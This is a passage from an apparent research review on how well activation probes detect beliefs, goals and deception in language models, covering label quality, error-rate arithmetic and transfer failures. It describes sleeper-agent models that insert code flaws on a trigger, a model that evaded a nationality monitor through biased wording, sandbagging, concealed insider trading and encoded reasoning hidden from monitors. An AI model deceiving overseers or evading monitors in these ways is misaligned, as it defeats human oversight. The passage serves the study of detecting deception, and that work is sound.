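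A drop in that probability is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it could have other explanations. Any large change to the activations might disrupt the model, so researchers should compare the effect with that of a random shift of the same size. The direction might also control only the choice between the words "True" and "False".

An example from Herrmann and Levinstein suggests a harder test. Someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers shift the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If those activations encode a belief the model uses, the model should recommend the newspaper. If the shift affects only the model's use of the words "True" and "False", the advice should stay the same. Herrmann and Levinstein say comprehensive tests of this kind, covering many subjects and tasks, don't exist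 yet.

Researchers can also try to change the belief and see whether the behaviour and the probe follow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to instil 24 false claims in language models, one at a time, using a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to parts of the network, or further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers then gave the models tasks such as writing code to run a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that were prompted or further trained tended to apply the claim in these tasks, whereas the direct edits mostly failed.

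The prompted models often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it over four turns, but the models with further training mostly defended it. A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, also classified most of the prompted claims as true. A positive result from such a probe may therefore mean only that the model is temporarily going along with a claim.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained on 59 of 60 claims at a time and tested on the one left out. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every implanted claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

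The model may have believed some of the falsehoods that the probes caught. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe responded partly to how "normal" a claim was, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. They also implanted 20 true claims, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

### Misleading people without lying

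Even a perfect belief probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr Bronston, whom an examiner asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company once had an account in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't.

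Berger first tested whether three models could deceive without lying when told to. He gave them 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times. Berger then ran all the answers through the models and applied truth probes. He had trained some on single sentences and others on sentences that answered a question in a short dialogue.

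| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentences | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Sentences | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentences | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

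Probes trained on sentences detected lies significantly better than misleading answers in all three models. Training the probes on dialogue narrowed the gap and, for Mistral, reversed it.

Berger takes this as a reason to train deception probes on dialogues. But the same results count against using either kind of probe to detect belief. A probe that detected only what a model takes to be false should flag misleading truths about as often as honest answers. The sentence-trained probes flagged them two to three times as often, and the dialogue-trained probes four to twelve times as often. Berger suggests that dialogue training may lead probes to detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. The probes may also have responded to irrelevance, since one misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is about the prey of African predators. Irrelevance can't explain the results for single sentences,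 where the probe had no question to compare the answer with, so something else, such as style, must also have contributed.

### Telling a goal from an intention or a role

Evidence that a probe tracks a goal has to come from what the model does in different situations. A goal isn't true or false, so accuracy on questions with known answers can't help identify one.

Suppose someone has secretly trained an assistant to increase a shoe company's sales. A probe for this goal flags a conversation in which the assistant recommends the company's shoes. The assistant might have the goal, but it might also be following an instruction to play a salesman, or have formed an intention that lasts only for this conversation. It might only have a habit of naming the company whenever shoes come up.

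Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. Deleting the instruction should end a role but not a goal. Starting a new conversation with no record of the old one should end an intention formed there. Asking the assistant to summarise reviews, or to write software that selects suppliers, should show whether it finds different ways to help the company. The most informative test would change what the assistant believes about the effects of its actions. If it learns that praising the shoes on a certain website will reduce sales, an assistant with the goal should stop praising them there, whereas one with only a habit would carry on.

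The probe's output should follow the same pattern. It should stay high when the assistant has the goal but the best way to pursue it is to say nothing about shoes, and low when an ordinary model plays a shoe salesman on request. A causal test would suppress the direction the probe uses. All the ways the assistant helps the company should then disappear, but it should still be able to write an advertisement when asked.

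Models that researchers have trained to have a hidden objective, like the one in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, are useful for testing probes because the researchers know which objective they tried to instil. But training can produce the expected behaviour without the expected internal state. The post *Did you lie?* reports that most existing models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

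To deal with this, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the study behind the post, trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on tasks left out of the training. When a prompt induced the lie, probes and other detectors generally did better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Another language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, partly because Cooney's checks favoured models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

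These were hidden beliefs rather than hidden goals, but the result is a reason for caution about goal probes too. Testing a probe on models prompted to play a part doesn't show that it will work when training has produced the state. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe succeeded, however, which shows that detection is possible in at least one trained model.

A probe could also be detecting unrelated effects of the training. Following the example of Slocum and colleagues' 20 true claims, researchers could give a second model the same amount and kind of training towards a harmless goal that it openly admits, then check that the probe doesn't flag it. The results would still cover only goals installed on purpose, and a goal that arose by accident might leave different traces. A negative result is also weak evidence if training has rewarded evasion, since *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*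 (2026) describes a model trained to defeat the paper's own detector.

### Might there be no belief or goal to find?

Some sceptics think searching for a model's beliefs is a mistake. Murray Shanahan, as well as Emily Bender and her colleagues, have argued that language models only predict which words follow which, without regard to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

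*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) discusses an argument that this answer doesn't address. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but snow has no beliefs. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. For example, it isn't a mistake to imagine that you are a head chef when you aren't, but it would be a mistake to believe it. Beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, even if they represent the world falsely. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs, however much information a probe finds. Hofweber and colleagues think the argument has force for those models but not for all language models, because later training that rewards truthful answers can give internal states the aim of being true.

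Whether a state is strictly a belief affects whether we should call a model's false statement a lie. It matters less for monitoring, because if the state tracks the truth and guides what the model does, a probe for it could still warn people when an answer conflicts with that state.

Monitoring would suffer more if the model had no single state for the probe to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this may be the case, and think it then wouldn't be very helpful to say that models have beliefs. One of Slocum and colleagues' models shows what this could look like. After training on documents which said that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither "believes it" nor "disbelieves it" fits both responses, but a probe with only those two labels still outputs one of them.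 Similarly, a model might act as a salesman under one prompt and a consumer advocate under another without having any lasting goal.

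## Where do labels come from when nobody knows what the model believes or wants?

Researchers calculate a decoder's sensitivity and false-positive rate by comparing its output with labels, so wrong labels make the rates wrong. Kozel's group could trust their labels because they knew each participant had hidden a ring or a watch in a locker. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a language model believes or wants. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough cases they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that this is the field's main obstacle.

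Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, put open-source models under pressure in 12 kinds of situation and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the errors involved sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own stated belief. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, but the original labels counted every change towards the user's view as sycophantic. GPT-5 was also an imperfect judge, agreeing with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples that both had labelled but on only 60% of the examples from games.

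### A reflex or a plan?

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, and they borrow a classification of animal behaviour to explain what doesn't count. A stick insect misleads predators simply by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. We could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by making its owner visibly sceptical. If the dog still whines, it is probably following a habit.

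One of their worked cases comes from a 2025 experiment led by Sebastian Farquhar. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it read the summary and made the decision. The researchers rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model began describing applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch.

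It is unclear whether to label those summaries as deception. The model might be planning to get information past the monitor, or it might have learned a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think finding out would take an investigation. The choice of label affects the score of any detector tested on these summaries. If the behaviour is a habit and researchers label it "deceptive", a detector that responds only to plans will appear to have missed every case.

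### Playing a part

Assistants like Gemini are trained to be honest, so researchers often get them to lie by putting them in a story. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a response as a lie if it contradicts the belief that researchers elicited from the model separately. In one of its scenarios, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took itself to be talking to the President. If it was instead writing a character who lies, it wasn't lying to anyone.

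To test this, they showed several Google models the MASK prompts, along with prompts that developers had written for actual products, and asked whether each was likely to come up in real use. All the models except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the product prompts. Because a yes-or-no question might lead a model toward one answer, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK, but rarely did for the product prompts.

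The test shows that Gemini can recognise these scenarios as artificial when asked. But the question itself draws attention to how realistic the prompt is, so the test doesn't establish that Gemini was treating the scenarios as fiction while it answered the President. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that MASK was meant to measure how often a model lies overall, not necessarily to label single answers.

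*A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which presented MASK before this criticism appeared, says that it leaves out fictional scenarios and games such as poker, and tests situations in which people expect honesty. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of scenarios. But when a scenario involves a press officer misleading a journalist, the deception is serious only if the journalist is real, and a model may have worked out that the journalist is invented.

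A more radical reply came from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who asked whether Smith and colleagues' distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver makes sense for language models at all. A human actor has a self to return to and will drop the part if the theatre catches fire, but the honest assistant that a model presents may be only the most probable of many characters it can produce. On this view, the important question for safety is whether the model would stop playing the part in a real emergency. I think overseers do need to know this, but it doesn't make labelling easier because, as the commenter admits, it is hard to test without creating a real emergency.

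### Gemini, told that it is Qwen

Labelling a lie by comparing two of a model's answers assumes that the model's belief didn't change between them. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by giving Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a rival model. A model's false claim about its own identity seems like an ideal test case, because the task is simple and nothing in the text shows that the claim is a lie.

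But Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen only when Smith and colleagues presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be, or used prompts that bordered on jailbreaks. When it was playing the MASK characters, by contrast, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again once they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

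They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. But this difference doesn't rule out obedience, since a model trained to follow system prompts closely might treat a flat statement as binding and a request to pretend as something it can drop later.

Other evidence suggests that most role-play doesn't change a model's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and applied truth probes to falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After further training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity almost every time, but the falsehoods' scores rose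 by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the falsehoods 14% of the time. The probe can detect bigger changes, since the scores of some false claims rose by 0.28 in a model whose training had made it broadly malicious.

This counts against explaining role-play in general as a change of belief. It leaves the Qwen case open, because a model's identity isn't a settled fact about the world in the way that the aether's nonexistence is. It also relies on truth probes, so anyone who used such results to label test cases for another probe would be checking one probe against another.

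### Known falsehoods as the target

Smith and colleagues examine several ways around these problems. One is to test only whether the model is saying something it believes to be false, without looking for intent. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define lies this way in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and investigators could use a falsehood detector to check a suspect model's answers to follow-up questions.

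A lie-detection researcher who replied to Smith and colleagues on LessWrong defends this target. The researcher argues that for many factual statements, there is a measurable fact about whether a model believes them, and that it is worth knowing when a model contradicts its beliefs even if nobody knows why. The researcher also recommends the DeepMind paper to everyone in the field, and says that criticism from its team led to a correction in one of the researcher's own test sets.

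Smith and colleagues answer that the same difficulties return, because a model can give a wrong answer by reflex, a prompt can change its belief, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues settle the last point by defining false claims made in character as lies. This makes the labels consistent, but a model can then be labeled as lying when it is playing a role and not trying to mislead anyone.

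Even labels based on plain facts can be wrong. Liars' Bench, a collection of lie-detection tests, includes multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A model is labeled "lying" if it answers correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly when the user seems dangerous. Cooney had another model check the official answers for Llama 3.3 70B's responses, and it disputed 13% of the answers behind "honest" labels and 34% of those behind "lying" labels. Cooney is unsure how much this matters, because a model that consistently gives the official answer in harmless settings may well believe it. Giving a different answer could then still be a lie, even if the official answer is wrong.

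I would trust this workaround for settled facts, but much less for goals. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a contest for lie detectors, reports that the test lies were often factual claims that a judge could check without understanding goals or intent. Asking a model about its goals is a poor substitute. When Cooney asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a "hidden objective", it answered yes, although nobody had given it one, but it answered no when asked about a "secret objective" instead.

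### Written reasoning as the label

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user and then does so, Smith and colleagues think the "deceptive" label is generally unambiguous. The "honest" label is less reliable, because a model can deceive without writing down its intention, and researchers who rely on the reasoning alone will label every such case honest. They then can't tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

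Smith and colleagues expect this problem to become more serious. Models can do more and more computation without writing anything, they may learn to encode their reasoning so that a monitor can't read it, and future designs may not reason in ordinary language at all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 Fortune article about reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a new architecture. The reports alarmed safety experts who fear that this architecture makes models harder to control.

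*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates two requirements for labels taken from a model's written reasoning. The reasoning has to reflect the model's computation, and the monitor has to interpret the reasoning correctly. A monitor that interprets the text perfectly will still assign wrong labels if the text leaves out what drove the answer. How faithfully the reasoning reflects the computation also seems to vary between situations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that it depends on where and how a prompt delivers cues about preferences, so checking the reasoning in one setting doesn't show that it is faithful in another.

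On the more hopeful side, Cooney cites a 2026 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reporting that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning. Cooney's own experiments show how to support a label with behaviour. Some of the models had a hidden belief about the user's gender and denied it when asked. Their training data had included reasoning that mentioned the belief, so they might only have been reciting it. The researchers therefore gave them new tasks in which gender mattered indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%.

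This is the firmest support for labels from written reasoning, but Cooney points out a circularity. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method has already caught. The test set leaves out models that never write the belief down, and people need a probe most for those models.

### Models trained to deceive

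Smith and colleagues had hoped to train a known belief into a model and then simply assume the model held it. They now think researchers have to check such a belief in the same ways as any other.

Cooney's doubts about existing models trained to lie come from a survey of seven model families. One group of researchers trained models to underperform on tests, but wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). An earlier model with a secret belief that the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

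A model that reveals its secret as soon as someone asks is too easy a test, but training it never to reveal the secret removes the simplest evidence that it has the belief. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing secrets that affect other behaviour, such as the user's gender, which can change a French translation. However, this limits which secrets they can study.

### Real cases, and hoping that simple ones generalise

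Another option is to study deception that nobody arranged. A model that uses software tools leaves a record of its actions, which can contradict its statements in a way that other statements can't. *AgentDecept* takes its positive cases from agents' runs. Its labels come from judgments about what the agents did, so the probe's scores measure agreement with those judgments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models whose censorship wasn't designed to test lie detectors. But a censored model might deny a fact automatically, just as Smith and colleagues suspect that some models unknowingly deny abilities they clearly have.

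They warned in 2025 that natural cases can be even harder to label than artificial ones, because there are more possible explanations for what the model did. They suggested naming specific observable behaviours, such as altering a test so that it passes, and detecting those. This changes the question, but it gives researchers labels they can check. Cooney similarly thinks a detector of general misbehaviour could be useful to auditors even if it can't support a confident claim about what a model believes.

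Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody can check without confirmed cases of strategic deception, and that people need to know whether the detector works before they do something as costly as withdrawing a model.

Hopkins and colleagues tried a smaller version of the experiment by training detectors on half of their lie types and testing them on the other half. The AUROC was 0.95 on the familiar types and 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones. The features that transferred were mostly superficial. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Hopkins and colleagues admit that some of their labels may be wrong for the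 reasons Smith and colleagues give, so wrong labels in the test data may explain part of the drop.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how simple training cases can mislead. If every example comes from a model that is supposed to tell the truth and does, "the true answer" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" have identical labels, and no amount of such data can determine which of them the probe has learned. When the model was supposed to give the false answer, the two labels differed, and the probes scored near zero as truth detectors. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases, with randomised codes for the answers, reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the same final layer, so the information was present there even though the original labels hadn't isolated it.

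### What wrong labels do to the error rates

Suppose researchers collect 100,000 ordinary transcripts and label them all honest, without knowing that 0.9% contain deception. Their detector has 90% sensitivity and an actual false-positive rate of 0.2%.

| | Really deceptive | Really honest | Total "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 810 | 198 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 98,902 | 98,992 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

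The researchers count 1,008 false positives and report a rate of about 1%, five times the true one. But 810 of those flags, or 80%, are correct. In general, if u is the share of hidden positives, s the sensitivity and f the true false-positive rate,

measured false-positive rate = us + (1 − u)f

This makes the detector's flags look much less trustworthy than they are. At a base rate of 1%, 82% of its flags would be correct, but the measured rate implies only 47%. It can also lead engineers to choose a bad threshold. If they require a measured rate of 0.5%, the detector can catch at most 56% of the hidden deception (0.5/0.9), even if it never flags an honest transcript.

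A developer could abuse this argument by explaining away every false alarm as deception that nobody noticed. A measured false-alarm rate of 1% is equally consistent with there being no hidden deception and the true rate being 1%, and only better labels can show which explanation is right. Reviewers should relabel a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts without seeing the detector's output. If they reread only the flagged ones, every correction will make the detector look better.

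Artificial positives can cause the opposite error and make a detector look better than it is. Imagine a test set of 1,000 lies, 900 of them role-play on instruction and 100 strategic deception. The detector catches 95% of the role-play, which has obvious cues, and 40% of the strategic deception. It flags 855 + 40 = 895 cases, and the researchers report a sensitivity of 89.5%. (Mislabelling can also lower the figure. If a third of the "lies" were honest mistakes, a perfect detector would seem to catch only two thirds of them.)

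Labels taken from a model's written reasoning can produce both kinds of error in the same test, because they mark deception only where the model has put it into words and leave silent deception among the "honest" cases.

An inflated sensitivity does the most harm when the detector finds nothing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is strategically deceiving its users, and the detector, whose actual false-positive rate is 0.2%, doesn't flag it. Using the reported sensitivity of 89.5%, the investigator would lower the chance of deception to about 1%. Using the actual sensitivity of 40%, the chance is still about 6%.

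## What error rates have deception probes achieved?

The best-known error rates for a deception probe come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reported that a probe caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary chat. At those rates, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 95, which is the ratio for the imaginary decoder in the base-rate table.

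### From whale facts to insider trading

To train the probe, researchers told Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then gave it a plain factual statement. They supplied the statement themselves, so the words were the same in both cases and only the instruction differed. A logistic regression then learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The model has therefore read "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting falsehood.

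Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model, acting as a stock trader, conceals insider trading from its manager, and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the setting. This transfer is impressive because the whale facts used in training are unrelated to stock trading.

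But the 1% false-positive rate and the AUROC use different negatives (cases without the target state). The researchers set the threshold on chat unrelated to deception, whereas the AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the same kind of scenario. A probe that responded to any conversation about secrets and rule-breaking could rarely flag ordinary chat and still flag many honest responses in a trading scenario.

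The binormal model gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the AUROC is 0.96, a threshold that catches 95% of deceptive responses also flags about 20% of the honest responses in the same scenario, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 5 instead of 95. If the AUROC is 0.999, the same threshold flags only 0.3% of those honest responses. The right negatives depend on how the probe is used. A company that screens all its traffic mostly needs to know how often the probe flags ordinary chat, while an investigator who asks a suspect model whether it broke the rules needs to know how often the probe flags a model that didn't.

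Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later tests found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves concluded that probes are promising for future monitoring but don't yet work well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

Anthropic had published a precursor in 2024, using "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answers "no". They subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far the activations from new prompts lay along it. These measurements separated the prompts that would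 trigger sabotage from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code.

Anthropic calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and for other questions, and reported the worse result. However, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the two states were unusually far apart in these models. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the hidden behaviour, and that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect.

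### Talk like a pirate

A change of tone was enough to break the probes in a test from May 2026. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using answers to 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive instructions. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean, slang or sarcastic, and applied the same probes to 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. These are the AUROCs:

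| Model size (parameters) | Original style | Average over eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar's explanation is that the probes learned small differences in style that the honest and deceptive instructions also produced. An instruction to talk like a pirate would overwrite those differences, especially in larger models, which follow instructions more closely.

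Training on more varied text seemed to solve the problem. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data.

That conclusion is too strong for the largest model, because the probe had also moved from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained without any extra styles averaged an AUROC of 0.485 on the four unfamiliar styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. The varied data directly account for the further rise to 0.983, and may also have helped indirectly, since Kumar picked the new layer during the varied training. Sarcasm remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.932 even after that training. Under the binormal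 model, a probe with that AUROC detects only about 41% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate.

Kumar also found that between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were actually correct, because the model had failed to lie or had ignored the instruction. The probes scored these answers about as high as the successful lies. In the largest model, the AUROC was 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the successful lies. So the probes were detecting that the model had been told to deceive, or perhaps that it intended to, rather than that it had said something false. The instruction and the intention always occur together in this experiment, so it can't show which of them the probes detect, and the experimenters already know the instruction.

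Other evidence suggests that probes can detect more than the instruction. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) applied probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, after telling it to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Sometimes the model obeyed, and sometimes it gave the right answer anyway. The probes reliably separated the two cases even though the instruction was the same, so they can't have been detecting only the instruction. Changing the activations along the probe's direction also changed how dishonest the model was, which is causal evidence that accuracy alone can't provide. The probe might still be tracking whether the answer is wrong rather than whether the model means to mislead.

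### One probe for every kind of lie?

Probes transfer worse when the kind of deception changes than when only the style does. Kumar trained separate probes on the factual questions, role-played deception, and questions from MASK, in which models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Each probe was almost perfect on its own kind of data. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK.

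An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe gives the lie a lower score than the honest answer in about 85% of pairs. Reversing the scores would make the probe a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.853, but only someone who already had labelled lies of the new kind would know to reverse them.

Natarajan and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. AUROC averaged 0.689 across the datasets. It was 0.984 for a game in which the model had been told to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for lies told under pressure about well-known facts.

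They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find the reason. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. So they wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and trained a probe for each. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each collection raised it to 0.797.

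The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same responses on which they measured it. To check for this, they chose a probe using half of a collection and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage seems to be real. When they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

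Natarajan and colleagues give an example that shows why a general probe can fail. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model tells the truth, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies does not. The researchers suspect that the standard probe responds when the model departs from its role, which in this case requires lying.

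The recipe might have done so much worse here than at Apollo because Apollo's model was nearly eight times larger. Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason.

But Llama-3.3-70B, the model in Apollo's study, has also produced some of the worst results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports that when the creators of the original Liars' Bench tested a probe on that model's denials of dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.12. Its own tests used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and a linear probe trained on data that included fabrications, exaggerations and omissions:

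| What the model lies about | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user (for example, that it is human) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

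At the default threshold, the probe caught at most 1% of the denials in the last row. More complex probes did little better. Another method was to ask the model "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in "No" as its answer and probe the activations at that point. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that this distinguished deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly, but here its average AUROC was 0.41.

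The right-hand column comes from probes that read the model's reaction to that same follow-up question, so it isn't an exact comparison. Still, it agrees with Natarajan and colleagues, who found that a probe trained on part of a collection had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. The activations usually contain something that separates the lies from the honest answers. It just isn't the same thing each time, and some of it may be nothing more than a quirk of how researchers assembled a particular collection. (Some of the failures may also be the fault of the labels, since a denial of dangerous knowledge could be a trained reflex.)

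So a published AUROC of 0.99 is weak evidence that a probe will detect kinds of deception that weren't in the test. This is a problem for anyone investigating an unfamiliar model, because they don't know which kind to expect.

### Training on a handful of lies

If each kind of deception needs its own probe, researchers will need confirmed examples of each kind, and they may have very few. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. For an honesty task, they used Llama-3.3-70B's responses to MASK. They also tried spam detection, a much easier task, with Gemma 2 9B.

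Tyagi and Heimersheim found that it was usually better to keep all the honest answers they had (340 for MASK) and give the few lies more weight than to match three lies with three honest answers. For their five best probes, this raised the AUROC on MASK by an average of 0.055. The share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 3.4 percentage points, and the share of spam emails caught rose by 9.3 points. Having another language model write variations on the few positive examples also helped with spam. Doubling the set of positives with these variations helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the other model's writing style.

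These gains start from a poor baseline, and they don't show that a probe trained on three positives has low error rates. The test lies also came from the same benchmark as the training lies. In probes trained on spam emails and tested on text messages, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught. The word "reliable" in the title therefore overstates what the experiments show. The practical advice is still useful, because honest examples are easy to collect and a developer may have only two examples of a model deceiving people.

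### False alarms per turn and per run

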